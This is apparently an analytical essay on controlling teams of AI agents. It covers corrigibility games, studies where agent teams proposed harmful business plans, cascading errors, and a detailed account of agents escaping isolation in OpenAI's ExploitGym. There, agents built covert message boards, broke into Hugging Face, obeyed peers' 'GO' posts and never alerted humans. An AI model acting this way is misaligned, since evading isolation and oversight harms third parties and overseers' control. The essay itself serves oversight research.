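Agent 2's choice adds the same amount to the value of each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which option is best. An agent that waits when alone therefore also waits when other agents are present, however many there are. This roughly describes two assessors working on unrelated claims. It doesn't apply to two agents that might each order a plumber for the same leak, because the second plumber adds no value.

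When values don't add up, what matters is how much agent 1's action contributes once agent 2 has acted. If both acting is worth $f(u_1, u_2)$, this contribution is

$$z = f(u_1, u_2) - u_2$$

Agent 1 is willing to wait while agent 2 acts if and only if its belief about $z$ passes the single-agent test. For the first advertising agent, $z = 0.4u_1 - 0.4u_2$. The mean of $z$ is $0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.4 \times 0.48 = 0.384$, and its variance is $0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32$, which gives a bound of 0.16. The mean is well above the bound, so the agent fails the test and launches.

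The agents' disagreement causes most of the harm here. If each agent thought the two campaigns equally good, the mean of $z$ would be 0 for both, and neither would want to launch just because the other had. Sharing information between agents might therefore help, although in the model their beliefs are fixed and they can't communicate.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because slight departures from it can break the guarantee. Suppose acting together adds 0.15 to the sum. With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, an agent whose own action has an expected value of 0.4 passes the test alone, but $0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55$ is over the bound of 0.5, so it acts if the other does. An agent that started at 0.1 would still wait. A small departure from additivity affects only agents that were already close to acting, so a designer can still get most of the benefit by keeping tasks nearly independent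 and agents well inside the bound.

### Taking away the option to act

In the off-switch game, acting means bypassing human oversight, and defenders of orchestration oversight can reasonably reply that an agent can do this only if someone has left it a way. Suppose the advertising agents can only submit a campaign, and the software publishes nothing until the manager approves it. Each agent can then only wait or switch off, and waiting is better whatever the other agent does. The same is true of the two nations. If acting is not an option, waiting gives 6 or 5 and switching off gives 0, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

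The reply works where one authority controls the only way to bring about the consequence. The manager has that control if the agents don't have the password to the advertising account, and the insurer has it if only the payment tool can move money. The theorem that corrigibility doesn't compose still holds in these cases, but it isn't a problem because control doesn't depend on whether the agents would wait.

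Two rival governments, by contrast, can each put a gate only on their own system. One gate may still be enough. If nation 2 can see that system 1 can't act without approval, system 1 can be expected to wait, and system 2 then does better by waiting (a payoff of 6) than by acting (4). But if nation 2 doesn't believe the gate is real and its system acts, nation 1 gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had without a gate.

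A single gate would also fail if acting while the other side waits were worth 7 instead of 4, because System 2 would then act even if it knew the other system was waiting. Neither government would want to install a gate without proof that the other had done so. Getting that proof would take something like an arms-control treaty with inspections. Companies whose agents compete for the same contract or trade could face a milder version of the problem.

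Even an approval gate that no agent can bypass doesn't improve the overseer's decisions. An agent that would have acted without approval because its overseer has poor judgement now has to wait for that overseer to decide.

Where no gate is possible, developers could try to build agents that wait for reasons other than doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of built-in values that guarantees corrigibility in one version of the single-agent game. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that, in particular cases, designers can make several agents corrigible by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about how rational the person is. Both approaches require developers to set an agent's values or beliefs, which nobody can yet do reliably in a language model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues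 in which even an agent that shares its overseer's goals may resist shutdown because it knows something the overseer doesn't.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

The off-switch games are about idealised agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested real models. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which agents with narrow roles lost sight of the whole problem. The researchers, from Anthropic and the MATS research programme, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running the same model, mostly Claude Opus 4.1.

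In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client whose most profitable option would harm people. The researchers based each task on a case that a US federal agency had brought against a company. The agents in the team had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and worked by emailing one another. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate a discussion among them, so that role-playing alone wouldn't explain any difference between it and the team.

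In the other two tasks, a team wrote software. One program recommended news articles in a simulation where false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

Each result got a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Language models graded the proposals, basing the business score on criteria from consulting competitions and the ethics score on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The ethics score for proposals therefore measures how well the model followed its developer's principles, which is narrower than whether it behaved well. For the software, the researchers ran the programs and counted views, costs, false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

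On average, the Opus 4.1 teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agents. One of the largest gaps came from a bank that wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans within 18 months. The bank mentioned that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who kept extending their loans and paying late fees. According to the researchers' summary, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target these borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offering their residents loans designed for repeated refinancing. It also planned paperwork to help the bank defend itself to regulators.

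Refusals earn high ethics scores, and single agents refused more often than teams, but this explains only part of the gap between them. On the original seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points on ethics, and by 2.27 after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38. This check covered only 74 proposals, each rated by one person, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

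The way the teams divided the work partly explains this. Single agents consistently reasoned about the ethics, but a team's agent that had to produce financial projections didn't consider whom the loans would hurt, because that wasn't part of its task.

Some agents objected, but it rarely helped. Colleagues ignored their emails and then left the objectors off later ones, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from agents that had agreed. In other cases, agents responded to a harmful idea by adding caveats instead of rejecting it. Reviewers on the software teams could reject a colleague's code, but they tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

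In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote a formula that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. False stories made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. This may have been a mix-up rather than a choice to sacrifice accuracy to attract readers, since the formula would make sense for a list of articles for fact-checkers to review first. If so, the example is closer to miscoordination than to bad ethics, though readers would have received the false stories either way.

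### Would a better-designed organisation close the gap?

When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, much of the gap between teams and single agents on ethics closed. Anthropic released the model in November 2025 after testing it specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents on ethics.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
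|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in teams, so the gap between the two settings did not change. Averages also hide the worst cases. On two consultancy tasks, about a car plant and an election, a few Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, and just one such proposal can get a company into trouble. The GPT models in the study showed no consistent gap, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when alone and teams of GPT-5-mini struggled to send correctly formatted emails.

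In the consultancy tasks, the teams' lead on business shrank from 0.550 to 0.062 along with the ethics gap. This suggests that much of their original advantage came from proposing things the single agent wouldn't. The researchers picked tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the result doesn't show that teams have little to offer on ordinary work.

Rearranging the team made much less difference than changing the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, which varied in their roles, their contact lists and whether they had a hierarchy. None of this had much effect on ethics. The number of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered more, and even a few made an otherwise well-behaved team worse. Shen and colleagues also report that simply adding reviews didn't close the gap.

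This is evidence that a sensible arrangement of well-behaved agents can still behave badly. It is weaker evidence against the orchestration layer, because the layer can do more than decide who emails whom. Shen and colleagues leave monitor agents and constraints on the whole organisation to future work. Several such controls would address the failures they found. Routing code could attach the client's full request, and any limits on it, to every subtask. It could also halt the work when an agent objects until a person has dealt with the objection, so that other agents can't exclude the objector and carry on.

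Telling agents whom to listen to may not be enough, so the code may have to enforce it. Infobae describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

A final check from outside the team also looks promising. The graders in the study were language models, and they gave the harmful proposals low marks. Their scores agreed only moderately with those of the human raters (a correlation of 0.57), but a monitor that scored proposals on the same questions before they went out would probably have stopped the worst ones. The check could be exact for the news program, because the task allowed at most 5% misinformation and the researchers had articles that fact-checkers had already labelled.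 Ordinary code could have counted the false articles and blocked the release of both the team's program and the single agent's.

An organisation has to test the team of agents it intends to use to find out whether such controls would close the gap, because the supplier will mostly have tested single agents. When Anderson looked at developers' published safety reports in August 2026, the only multi-agent tests he found were a simulated business competition and some basic tests of ability in Anthropic's report on Opus 5.

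## Coordination that the designers did not provide for

How much an orchestration layer can control depends on the agents as well as the software. A gap such as the unchecked notes folder in the claims system matters more if agents depart from the structure their designers gave them and look for other ways to work together.

In two cases from 2026, a thousand or more agents built an organisation that nobody had designed for them. One group broke into another company, and the other wrote a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

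### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to exchange messages. Over the next few days, many of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

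Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluation organisation METR, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the fullest outside account. They found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

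The 90% counts only agents that were already on the board, and these were not typical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents mostly went there because they were stuck, and the ones that stayed for hours were presumably the most willing to cheat. The figure is good evidence that such a group acts together once it has formed, but it is little help in estimating how likely an agent picked at random would be to join an attack.

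### An organisation without a designer

The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. After about ten hours, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent shared its notes. The second agent chose to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and sent hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the second agent.

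The group therefore had something like an orchestrator, but didn't depend on one. The coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including every leading coordinator of the attack, stopped running at once, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Activity dropped sharply, but by the next day another agent was coordinating those that remained, and they had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. An overseer probably couldn't have stopped such a group by finding and switching off its leader.

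The agents also developed rules under which an agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate with a copy looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and took their silence as consent. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages, although at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

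The agents used owners, approval gates and identity checks, which an orchestration layer also provides, but they ran them for their own purposes and not always well. One agent complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their summaries of the transcripts may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The analysing agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. The summaries may also have made the group's reasoning look more innocent than it was.

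### Why the agents joined, and why nobody raised the alarm

Wijk and colleagues took the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour when most agents joined the attack and had it classified by motive. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would grade their work, or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
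| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A model did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it closely, so small differences mean little. But orders from other agents seem to have mattered much less than a problem the agents shared. They believed that the grader would reject their answers, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the grader worked. By OpenAI's account, many already had answers that it would have accepted, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

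Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead.

Agents could also restrain one another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning an attempt to manipulate a person into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

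No agent reported the problem to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, some saw no way to do it, and some reported the problem on the message board instead. An orchestration layer could easily give every agent a way to contact a person and an instruction to use it. It is unknown whether agents reasoning this way would do so, but testing it would take little effort.

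### What the failure of isolation shows

The incident didn't test a full oversight layer. OpenAI ran the tests without its monitors, and it had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company also says that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI stands to benefit from both findings, and it made them after it knew what to look for.

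The agents were isolated, however, and the isolation failed in two ways. They reached the internet by exploiting software flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. This failure is serious but familiar. The proof that hard limits bind any group of agents always relied on the code enforcing those limits being sound.

The messages are a bigger problem for that argument, because the agents could send them using only the permissions they held for ordinary work. OpenAI had specified what each agent could do but had not ensured that its actions would be invisible to the others, which is a much stricter requirement. An agent is isolated from another only if nothing the other does can change what it observes. A service that both can use usually doesn't provide this isolation unless somebody designed it to.

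A designer could block direct messages between all of the roughly 720,000 possible pairs among 1,200 agents and still leave every agent connected through one shared service. An insurer might make the same mistake with an error log, a calendar or a list of file names. To find every way its agents could communicate, it would have to list everything that one agent can change and another can read, not just the handoffs it planned.

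Removing a channel after agents have found it may not help for long. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, just after it had unknowingly wiped an earlier message board, and by the end of the next day the new agents had set up two more, about five hours apart. The agent that founded the second, more popular board didn't know about the first. Agents that had never seen the old board founded the new ones independently. This suggests that the rebuilding came from a tendency of the model, which deleting a board doesn't change, rather than from a group persisting in a goal.

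### What training may have contributed

OpenAI traces the tendency partly to how it trains models to work together. According to its technical report on the incident, its most advanced models learn to launch a small number of subagents and share work with them through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate, and the training process rewarded them for it. Over one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data that they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that the models had learned from authorised teamwork that collaborating is useful, and then collaborated without authorisation.

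The explanation is plausible, but a trend within one training run can't establish it. A better test would compare two models trained in the same way, except that only one worked with other agents. These agents might also have cooperated so readily for other reasons. Agents facing impossible tasks had a lot to gain from pooling their efforts. About 95% of the attackers ran the same model, and they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the readers were copies of the writer, working on similar tasks.

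Training to collaborate might also explain the deference mentioned earlier, when some agents gave up their chance of completing their own task because others wanted them to run a risky experiment. One of them reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Yet designers would want a subagent to accept a legitimate orchestrator's decision to end its work.

Agents therefore need a way to tell whether instructions come from a legitimate orchestrator. OpenAI says it is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The orchestration layer can help by delivering genuine assignments through a channel that other agents can't write to. But this helps only if agents ignore assignments that arrive any other way, and the agents on the board didn't ignore them.

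Developers are unlikely to stop training models to work in groups, because it makes them more capable. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI's models now sometimes train alongside other agents, which they have tools to message and are encouraged to work with to achieve objectives. In September 2026, two months after the attack, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days.

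### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic's experiment with Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of unplanned organisation that went well. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents' job was to formalise it, which means writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The language used here was Lean.

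Anthropic had already done this once, in an 11-day run that used Prove2Me, a platform people had built to divide big theorems into small tasks and track which results depended on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. This fits Anthropic's 2025 statement that agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating" in real time.

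In the second run, which Martin and colleagues described in November 2026, one lead agent and 999 helpers had only general tools, such as a shared database and a system for merging code. Nobody told them how to organise, and a Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes what they did. They started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 intermediate results), a short outline of the standard approach, and 47 smaller results from the earlier run. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for assigning tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work.

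Anthropic had set up a hierarchy in which one lead agent divided the work among helpers, but this hierarchy loosened as the run went on. The lead first gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three statements. The lead then set aside 47 statements that helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the hard statements, helpers gradually began to create subtasks and pick them up without waiting for the lead.

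The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at under 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished it after 28.4 hours, and 18 minutes later Lean confirmed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The second run shows that a thousand agents can devise a workable organisation in minutes, and change it as they go, without a platform that people designed for the purpose. The comparison with the first run's 11 days is weak evidence of whether agents organise themselves better than people can organise them, because the second team had the first team's results to build on and probably a better model.

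### Why this organisation did no harm

Lean checked every result before it counted, so the proof's correctness didn't depend on which agent had written a step, who had assigned it, or whether the plan was sensible. A bad decision by the lead could waste time but couldn't make an invalid step pass. Correctness here is compositional in the sense used earlier, because a proof built only from valid steps is itself valid.

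Without such a check, a project this size would be fragile. Suppose the final result needs all 2,418 subtasks to be right, and that each is right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance that the whole thing is right is

$$0.999^{2418} \approx 0.09$$

With Lean, the same error rate means that agents have to redo two or three subtasks.

The ExploitGym agents' work, like the Fermat team's, could be checked exactly. An agent has to submit a piece of data, called a flag, as evidence that it has broken into its target, and a program can check without error whether the flag is correct. But OpenAI wanted to know whether agents could find the flag by using a particular weakness, and a correct flag doesn't show how an agent got it. For the Fermat project, Anthropic wanted a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, however the agents found it. An exact check can replace control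 over how agents organise only when the output is all that matters.

A perfect check of the output still doesn't cover what agents do while producing it. Lean would have accepted the Fermat team's proof even if the team had broken into another company to get more computing power. Anthropic relied on other controls to prevent this, including the sealed environments, the single gateway and the classifier that examined each command. It let the agents organise themselves inside the boundary and concentrated on what could cross it. OpenAI had tried to prevent any contact between agents, but lost control of both their organisation and the boundary.

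This supports a modest version of the case for the orchestration layer, in which the layer doesn't have to dictate who works with whom as long as it controls the ways out of the system and can check the result. But the Fermat run was an easy test of that control. The agents had a legitimate way to communicate and an achievable task, so they had much less reason to look for a way out than agents with impossible tasks. Anthropic's experiments on groups of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, so the Fermat result can't be explained by Claude agents simply being better behaved. A more informative experiment would give a similar team a few statements that can't be proved and test whether the boundary still holds.

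### How many tasks have such a check

Even in mathematics, which is unusually well suited to automated checking, people have to make sure that a statement and its definitions mean what they intend. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement it was given. An agent that could edit a definition unnoticed might prove something easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof from the first run used only Lean's three standard axioms and no placeholders for missing steps, which rules out the most obvious shortcuts.

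Software is a middle case. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, without active human intervention and at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system on three types of processor. That is a demanding and largely objective test, but the compiler could still mishandle a program that nobody tried.

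The gap grows as projects become more ambitious. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, more than 1,000 agents spent eight days on a prototype of an operating system with a login screen. Anyone can check whether the login screen appears and accepts the right password, but it is much harder to show that it keeps out every intruder.

For many other tasks, the best available check is another model's judgement. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* says that Anthropic had a language model score its research agents' reports for factual accuracy, source quality and tool use. Such a grader may be useful, but agents can mislead it, and it may miss the same errors they do.

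| Task | What an exact check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Writing a compiler | Whether chosen programs build and pass their tests | Programs that nobody tried |
| Writing an operating system | Whether it installs and starts | Whether it is secure |
| Writing a research report | Whether each quotation appears in its source | Whether the report is accurate and fair |
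| Deciding an insurance claim | Whether the payment is under the limit and goes to the right account | Whether the claim is honest |

Nobody seems to have counted how much of the work organisations give to agents falls into each of these categories. Probably most tasks have an exact check for part of the output and few have one for all of it. Better models may enlarge the first group by making it easier to prove that software meets a specification, but somebody still has to write the specification.

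An exact measure isn't enough either. A trading agent's profit is an exact number, but the firm learns it only after the money has been made or lost. A sales team's revenue is also exact, but like ExploitGym's flag, it doesn't show how the team got it. An insurer could reasonably let a group of agents organise themselves to rewrite its payout calculator if it ran them in a sealed environment and could prove that the new program gave the same answer as the old one for every possible claim. If the agents organised themselves to decide which claims are honest, the insurer would have no such test, and it would need to know who had influenced each verdict.

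## Harm that arises while every agent stays within its permissions

The ExploitGym agents had to exploit software flaws before they could attack anyone. Many failures of multi-agent systems require no such exploit. Each agent uses only the tools it has, every call goes through the orchestration layer, and the layer approves every call because no rule forbids it. Preventing these failures depends on whether the rules describe the harm (the condition of specification), not on the layer's reach.

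A rule that is applied to each action separately, and that allows action $a$ and action $b$, also allows $a$ followed by $b$, a million repetitions of $a$, and every agent doing $a$ at once. A designer can prevent a harmful combination by forbidding one of the individually harmless actions altogether, but this makes the system less useful. The alternative is a rule that depends on what has already happened or on what other agents are doing, like the cap on total payments under an insurance policy.

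### Errors that grow as agents pass them on

In a cascading failure, one agent makes a mistake and others accept it and build on it. Suppose the intake agent in the claims system misreads an invoice for €180 as €1,800. The assessor finds that the policy covers the damage and returns a verdict of "pay". The payment agent sends €1,800 because the amount is under the ceiling, so the system overpays the claim even though no agent broke a rule.

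Small error rates add up quickly in a long chain. If each of ten handoffs succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure is enough to spoil the result, the chain succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose that software checks every handoff, catches 80% of the errors and gets them corrected. The failure rate per handoff falls from 5% to 1%, and

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

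The 95% figure is plausible. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) used records of multi-agent runs to estimate that handoffs are between 93% and 98% reliable, depending on which systems it looked at and which failures it counted. The difference between those rates becomes large over ten handoffs.

| Reliability of each handoff | Ten handoffs, no checks | Ten handoffs, checks that catch 80% of errors |
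|---|---|---|
| 93% | 48% | 87% |
| 95% | 60% | 90% |
| 98% | 82% | 96% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because one badly scanned invoice may cause several agents in the same run to make mistakes. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs free of errors, so the true success rate without checks is probably higher than the table suggests. But the check may fail on the same inputs as the agents, in which case it would raise the success rate by less.

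The estimate is based on records from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 1,600 of them from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. The paper sorts the failures into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. The systems tested failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. Redesigns raised success by 9.4% and 15.6% in two cases, so better structure helped but left most of the failures in place. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, and today's models would fail much less often. But some of the failures don't depend on a weak model. No agent, however capable, can tell that a plausible figure it receives is wrong if it has no access to the source.

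*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measured how often later agents repair earlier agents' mistakes, using multiple-choice questions and the chain of planner, executor and critic mentioned earlier. Repair rates ranged from 1.3% to 10%, depending on the model and its role. The later agents also turned right answers into wrong ones, at rates of up to 1.9%.

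Barrak then compared simple chains with structured chains, in which software validated each agent's output and passed it on in a consistent format. In the best case, three copies of one Claude model improved from 61.4% to 97.6% on programming questions, but the same three copies scored 79.6% before and 79.5% after on logic questions. Across the eight combinations of models, the average gain was about 17 percentage points on programming, 4 on exam questions and 2 on logic. The format probably rescued answers that the simple chain had garbled, rather than catching bad reasoning. The structured chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly eight to ten times as long, partly because they ran three agents instead of one.

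The position of a check in the chain affects how many errors it catches. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in the output of the first of four agents that together wrote financial reports. In their example, Boeing's costs appear as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong number, a writer agent attributes the rise to supply chains, and a reviewer agent with no source documents approves the reasoning. When software compared the figures with the sources after every handoff, 16.2% of the planted errors survived into the final report. When it compared them only at the end, 58.4% survived, barely fewer than the 60.7% that survived with no check.

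That comparison is unfair to the final check, because no agent came after it to correct the errors it found. A system that sent the faulty report back would have done better. But the errors did become harder to spot by the end. A GPT-4o judge without access to the sources noticed 72% of them in the first agent's output and 51% in the last agent's.

So comparing the intake agent's record with the invoice before the assessor sees it would have prevented the €1,800 payment. In Singh and Pawar's system, the first check caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught only 76.9%, so an insurer that can run only one check should put it first. *Maat* (2026) describes other fixed checks that can run later in the chain, such as whether the entities in one handoff match those in the next.

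Besides using more computing power, checks at every handoff can lower the quality of the output. In Singh and Pawar's test, reports with these checks scored 3.93 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.44 for reports with a final check. In about a third of the cases where a check removed a wrong figure, the next agent left a gap instead of using the correction. The method also needs a source to compare with, so it can check a figure against an invoice's printed total but can't check a judgment about whether a leak caused the damage, because no document contains the right answer.

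Sending every result through a central orchestrator is a looser version of the same control. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. By its measure, relative to a single agent, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 when they worked under an orchestrator. The orchestrated teams used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. However, the multiplication of errors had no significant effect on success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, so the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is a poor guide to how many more tasks a team would get right with an orchestrator.

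### The contact list that never existed

Some cascades contain no wrong figure that software could check. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that o3 told Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet responded by creating an empty file with the list's name.

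From then on, the agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. All four spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Reid and colleagues estimate that each agent lost more than eight hours. Any useful agent needs permission to create a file, search a folder and ask a colleague for help.

Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. An agent that opened the list would then have seen that Sonnet had created it empty at o3's request. Labels take up little storage, but every change to a file has to go through software that adds them. They also work only if agents take them into account, and these agents had already ignored people who told them the truth.

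A stricter orchestration layer could refuse to assign any task that relies on a file without a verified source. That would probably have ended the search on the first day, but it would also prevent agents from working with one another's drafts and notes, which is much of what a shared file system is for. The four agents already used models from more than one company, and this did not prevent the problem.

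### When agreement is weak evidence

An insurer worried about errors might have three assessors vote on each claim. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them err together:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three assessors are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the insurer has paid for three assessors but got the accuracy of one. Worse, a unanimous vote looks like confirmation. No rule on single actions can catch this false consensus, because each vote is an ordinary verdict.

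Real models are somewhere between these extremes. As mentioned earlier, two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). That figure covers 71 models on questions with three wrong options, where random errors would coincide 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An insurer that picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two with much the same weaknesses.

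Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which answer was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges that accurate would be right about 98% of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

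Polling more models doesn't reliably correct errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote didn't always select its answer.

The obvious orchestration control is to choose models whose errors differ. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker models shared few errors with the strongest ones, so a panel of both provided more independent evidence. On the 400 pairs, however, a mixed panel of 11 models scored 91.5%, slightly below the three strong models. On a second set of questions, which were about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. Whether variety is worth any loss in accuracy depends on the task, and an insurer can find out only by testing panels on claims it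 already knows the right answers to.

Another control sends some verdicts to a more careful reviewer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when it is a mistake to review only split votes and let unanimous ones through. In its model, nine voters are each wrong 20% of the time in ordinary cases. In one case out of ten, they all rely on the same bad evidence and are each wrong 90% of the time. Across all cases, unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time, almost always because the same bad evidence misled every voter.

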